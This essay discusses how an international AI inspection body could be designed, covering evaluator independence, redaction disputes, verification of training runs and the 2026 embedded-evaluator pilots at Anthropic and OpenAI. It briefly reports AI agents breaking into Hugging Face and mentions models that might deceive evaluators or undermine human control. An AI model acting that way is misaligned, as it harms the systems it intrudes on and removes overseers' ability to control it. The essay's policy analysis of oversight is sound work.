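Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. An international inspector would also have to declare links to governments, such as a pension or a promised job at home.

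An independent committee could choose the staff or the experts, which would answer the American complaint about how UN offices picked the members of the AI panel. The International Criminal Court has a committee that rates candidates for judge, but governments elect the judges and may ignore the ratings. Independent experts may also rely on staff who are not independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has an international advisory panel, but its secretariat is at the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, so a Chinese official could trust the panel and still wonder who edits the drafts.

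### What inspectors can see

Limiting what each inspector knows reduces the damage a disloyal one can do. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels. Only the researchers directly involved learn which unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by codename, according to METR (2026). These limits also help when staff are honest, because outsiders may attack an inspection body to get the labs' secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and that in May they tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a system it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

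If inspectors work on the developer's premises, the most valuable files can stay there. In the early 1980s, six countries with centrifuges for enriching uranium agreed that IAEA inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice to check that nobody is making weapons material, but that the operator may hide details of the machines. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets a state cover displays, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms.

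These limits protect secrets but also make some problems harder to find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the failures that led to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, because those failures arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees. An inspector with that access could learn a lot about how to build a rival model.

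### Checking a claim without seeing the model

Technical verification might ease this conflict. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for nuclear warheads. An inspector could use it to confirm that two warheads matched without learning their design. A later experiment tested the method on metal cubes instead of warheads, and no arms treaty has adopted it.

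An AI developer could prove that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the model's weights secret. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported a method that proves one such calculation for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, though the calculation itself takes a fraction of a second. Proving an entire frontier training run this way would take vastly more computation.

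Checking samples of a training run takes less computing than repeating all of it. In a scheme that Yonadav Shavit outlined in 2023, chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, and the developer keeps records of how it trained that model. Inspectors can then pick parts of the run at random and repeat them in the developer's building, on computers both sides trust. If the developer had falsified 5% of the segments, checking 60 at random would catch at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If it had falsified only 0.1%, the probability would be about 6%. Two honest runs can differ slightly because chips round numbers differently, so inspectors need to know how much difference to allow. Sampling declared records would not reveal a training run on undeclared chips.

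The Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees proposals discussed earlier would put a checking processor beside each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. Rivals could examine the processor's design instead of trusting an inspector, but they would have to trust its manufacturer.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field and identified six largely independent approaches. Three use chips or attached devices, and three depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They thought states could eventually use these approaches to verify rules on large-scale AI, but warned that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not faced serious attempts to defeat them. An AI body founded soon would therefore depend heavily on human inspectors.

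Better devices would not settle what to measure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" safety is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. A cryptographic proof could show that a lab ran an agreed test on the right model and reported the true score, but if the test was poor, rivals would still learn little about the danger.

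### The evaluator agreements of October and November 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried some of these safeguards with outside evaluators. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve METR's report on the model GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, as METR (2026) noted in the report. After the Hugging Face attack, both companies promised to give evaluators the kind of access employees have and control over their own publications. Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR staff had started working under these terms. On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models).

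The table compares three of the arrangements. It draws on the evaluators' own accounts, including Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and on Apollo's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
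| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company may remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
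| What the evaluator may disclose | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on the missing material | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

METR published its first results subject to Anthropic's redaction rights on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing this partial disagreement, which is decent evidence that the right to publish has some practical effect.

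However, readers could not check much of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion report on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is reasonable, but the company being assessed decided which information qualified. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

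OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to work on site, which gives the company much the same power over evaluators as states have over IAEA inspectors. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but it needs a fixed limit, or a company could postpone an embarrassing finding until after a product launch.

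Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that evaluators would have no access to OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four evaluator groups seemed free to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to people it had not approved in advance, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

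Independence is also fragile when the evaluator needs the company's goodwill. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies had influenced how it handled disputes over redactions and worded some claims. Goodfire's position is even more awkward. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned the idea down.

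All of these arrangements are private contracts, so they give governments no right to the findings and do not bind other labs. Transluce will send its complete report to a safety committee of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, but no public authority is entitled to a copy. Byrne (2026), who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report and did not get it. On 4 December he asked again, this time offering to keep it confidential, and gave the company a week to reply.

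A treaty could keep the useful terms and change who enforces them. Inspectors would have a legal right of access, and a small group of reviewers from several countries, sworn to secrecy, would rule on disputed redactions. Labs would dislike showing foreign reviewers the passages they most wanted to hide, even if the reviewers read them on the lab's premises, because the reviewers would still remember them.

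### Narrow mandates, appeals and sunset clauses

A narrow mandate addresses the fear that a majority will turn a safety agency into a means of redistributing technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Security Council in September 2026 that states begin with agreements everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and build systems to verify commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). But a mandate can be too narrow. Before 1991 the IAEA mostly checked the nuclear material that governments declared, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. An AI body that could visit only declared data centers could miss undeclared ones in the same way.

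Publishing methods and dissents makes it harder for managers to distort a finding in secret. The test questions would have to stay confidential, but the body could still publish how it scores results and handles disagreements.

A right of appeal helps a state that believes inspectors have treated it unfairly, but other members may be able to disable it by blocking the appointment of judges. The World Trade Organization appoints its appeals judges by consensus. The United States, which accused the appeals body of exceeding its powers, blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the body could no longer hear cases. Because the body now has no judges, a government that loses a trade dispute can often avoid a final ruling by appealing. An AI treaty could prevent this by keeping sitting judges in office until members agree on successors, and by letting an inspection go ahead during an appeal.

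Under a sunset clause, an agreement or power expires on a set date unless members renew it. This reassures states that fear permanent commitments. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely without a vote. A sunset clause can also make it easy for opponents to shut down a body. In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of the team investigating chemical attacks in Syria. The risk is lower if powers expire on different dates.

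### Leaving, or refusing a new rule

A notice period gives other members time to react when a state leaves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed to give only one more day's notice. An AI treaty should therefore require a state that suspends its withdrawal to give full notice again if it later decides to leave, and should keep inspections going until the last day of the notice period. Twelve months' notice is common in other organizations, but a lab could train several generations of models in that time, and a state that believed a rival was cheating would find it hard to wait that long.

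Some states would also want a right to freeze cooperation if a majority changed the rules over their objection. The International Whaling Commission has a similar protection, under which a member that objects to a new rule in time is not bound by it. In 1982 its members voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to stop commercial whaling, after many countries with no whaling industry had joined. Whaling states said this went against the founding treaty, which refers to the "orderly development" of their industry. Norway objected and still hunts whales. Japan also objected, but it withdrew its objection under American pressure and left the Commission in 2019.

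The objection rule kept Norway inside the organization, where other members could at least question it, but weakened the ban. A similar rule for AI would have to distinguish new powers from updates to technical limits. If a majority gave inspectors the power to order model transfers, an outvoted state could suspend data sharing under that power. It should not be able to stop existing inspections because a technical limit had changed, or it would object whenever a limit became inconvenient.

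### Whether the safeguards would leave a body too weak

Each safeguard gives somebody a way to slow or stop an inspection. A lab could challenge an inspector's nationality, then the scope of the visit, then the redactions, and finally appeal. Each step might be reasonable, but together they could take longer than training the next model. The objection that a body with these safeguards would be too weak to act is therefore serious, particularly in an emergency.

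Defenders reply that a weak body that the United States and China join may achieve more than a strong one they leave. The history of arms control supports this only in part. The IAEA began with limited powers and gained stronger ones after it failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Its members negotiated an additional protocol in 1997, which more than 140 states have brought into force. Nearly every major power also joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Negotiators tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

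The IAEA had staff in the field and routine access to build on, and governments learned from its failure in Iraq what powers it lacked. An AI body with modest powers could start in a similar way, with inspectors at declared data centers, a right to report refusals publicly and a fixed date for members to consider adding powers. If the body had no inspectors, rivals would learn very little from a state's membership about what its labs were doing.
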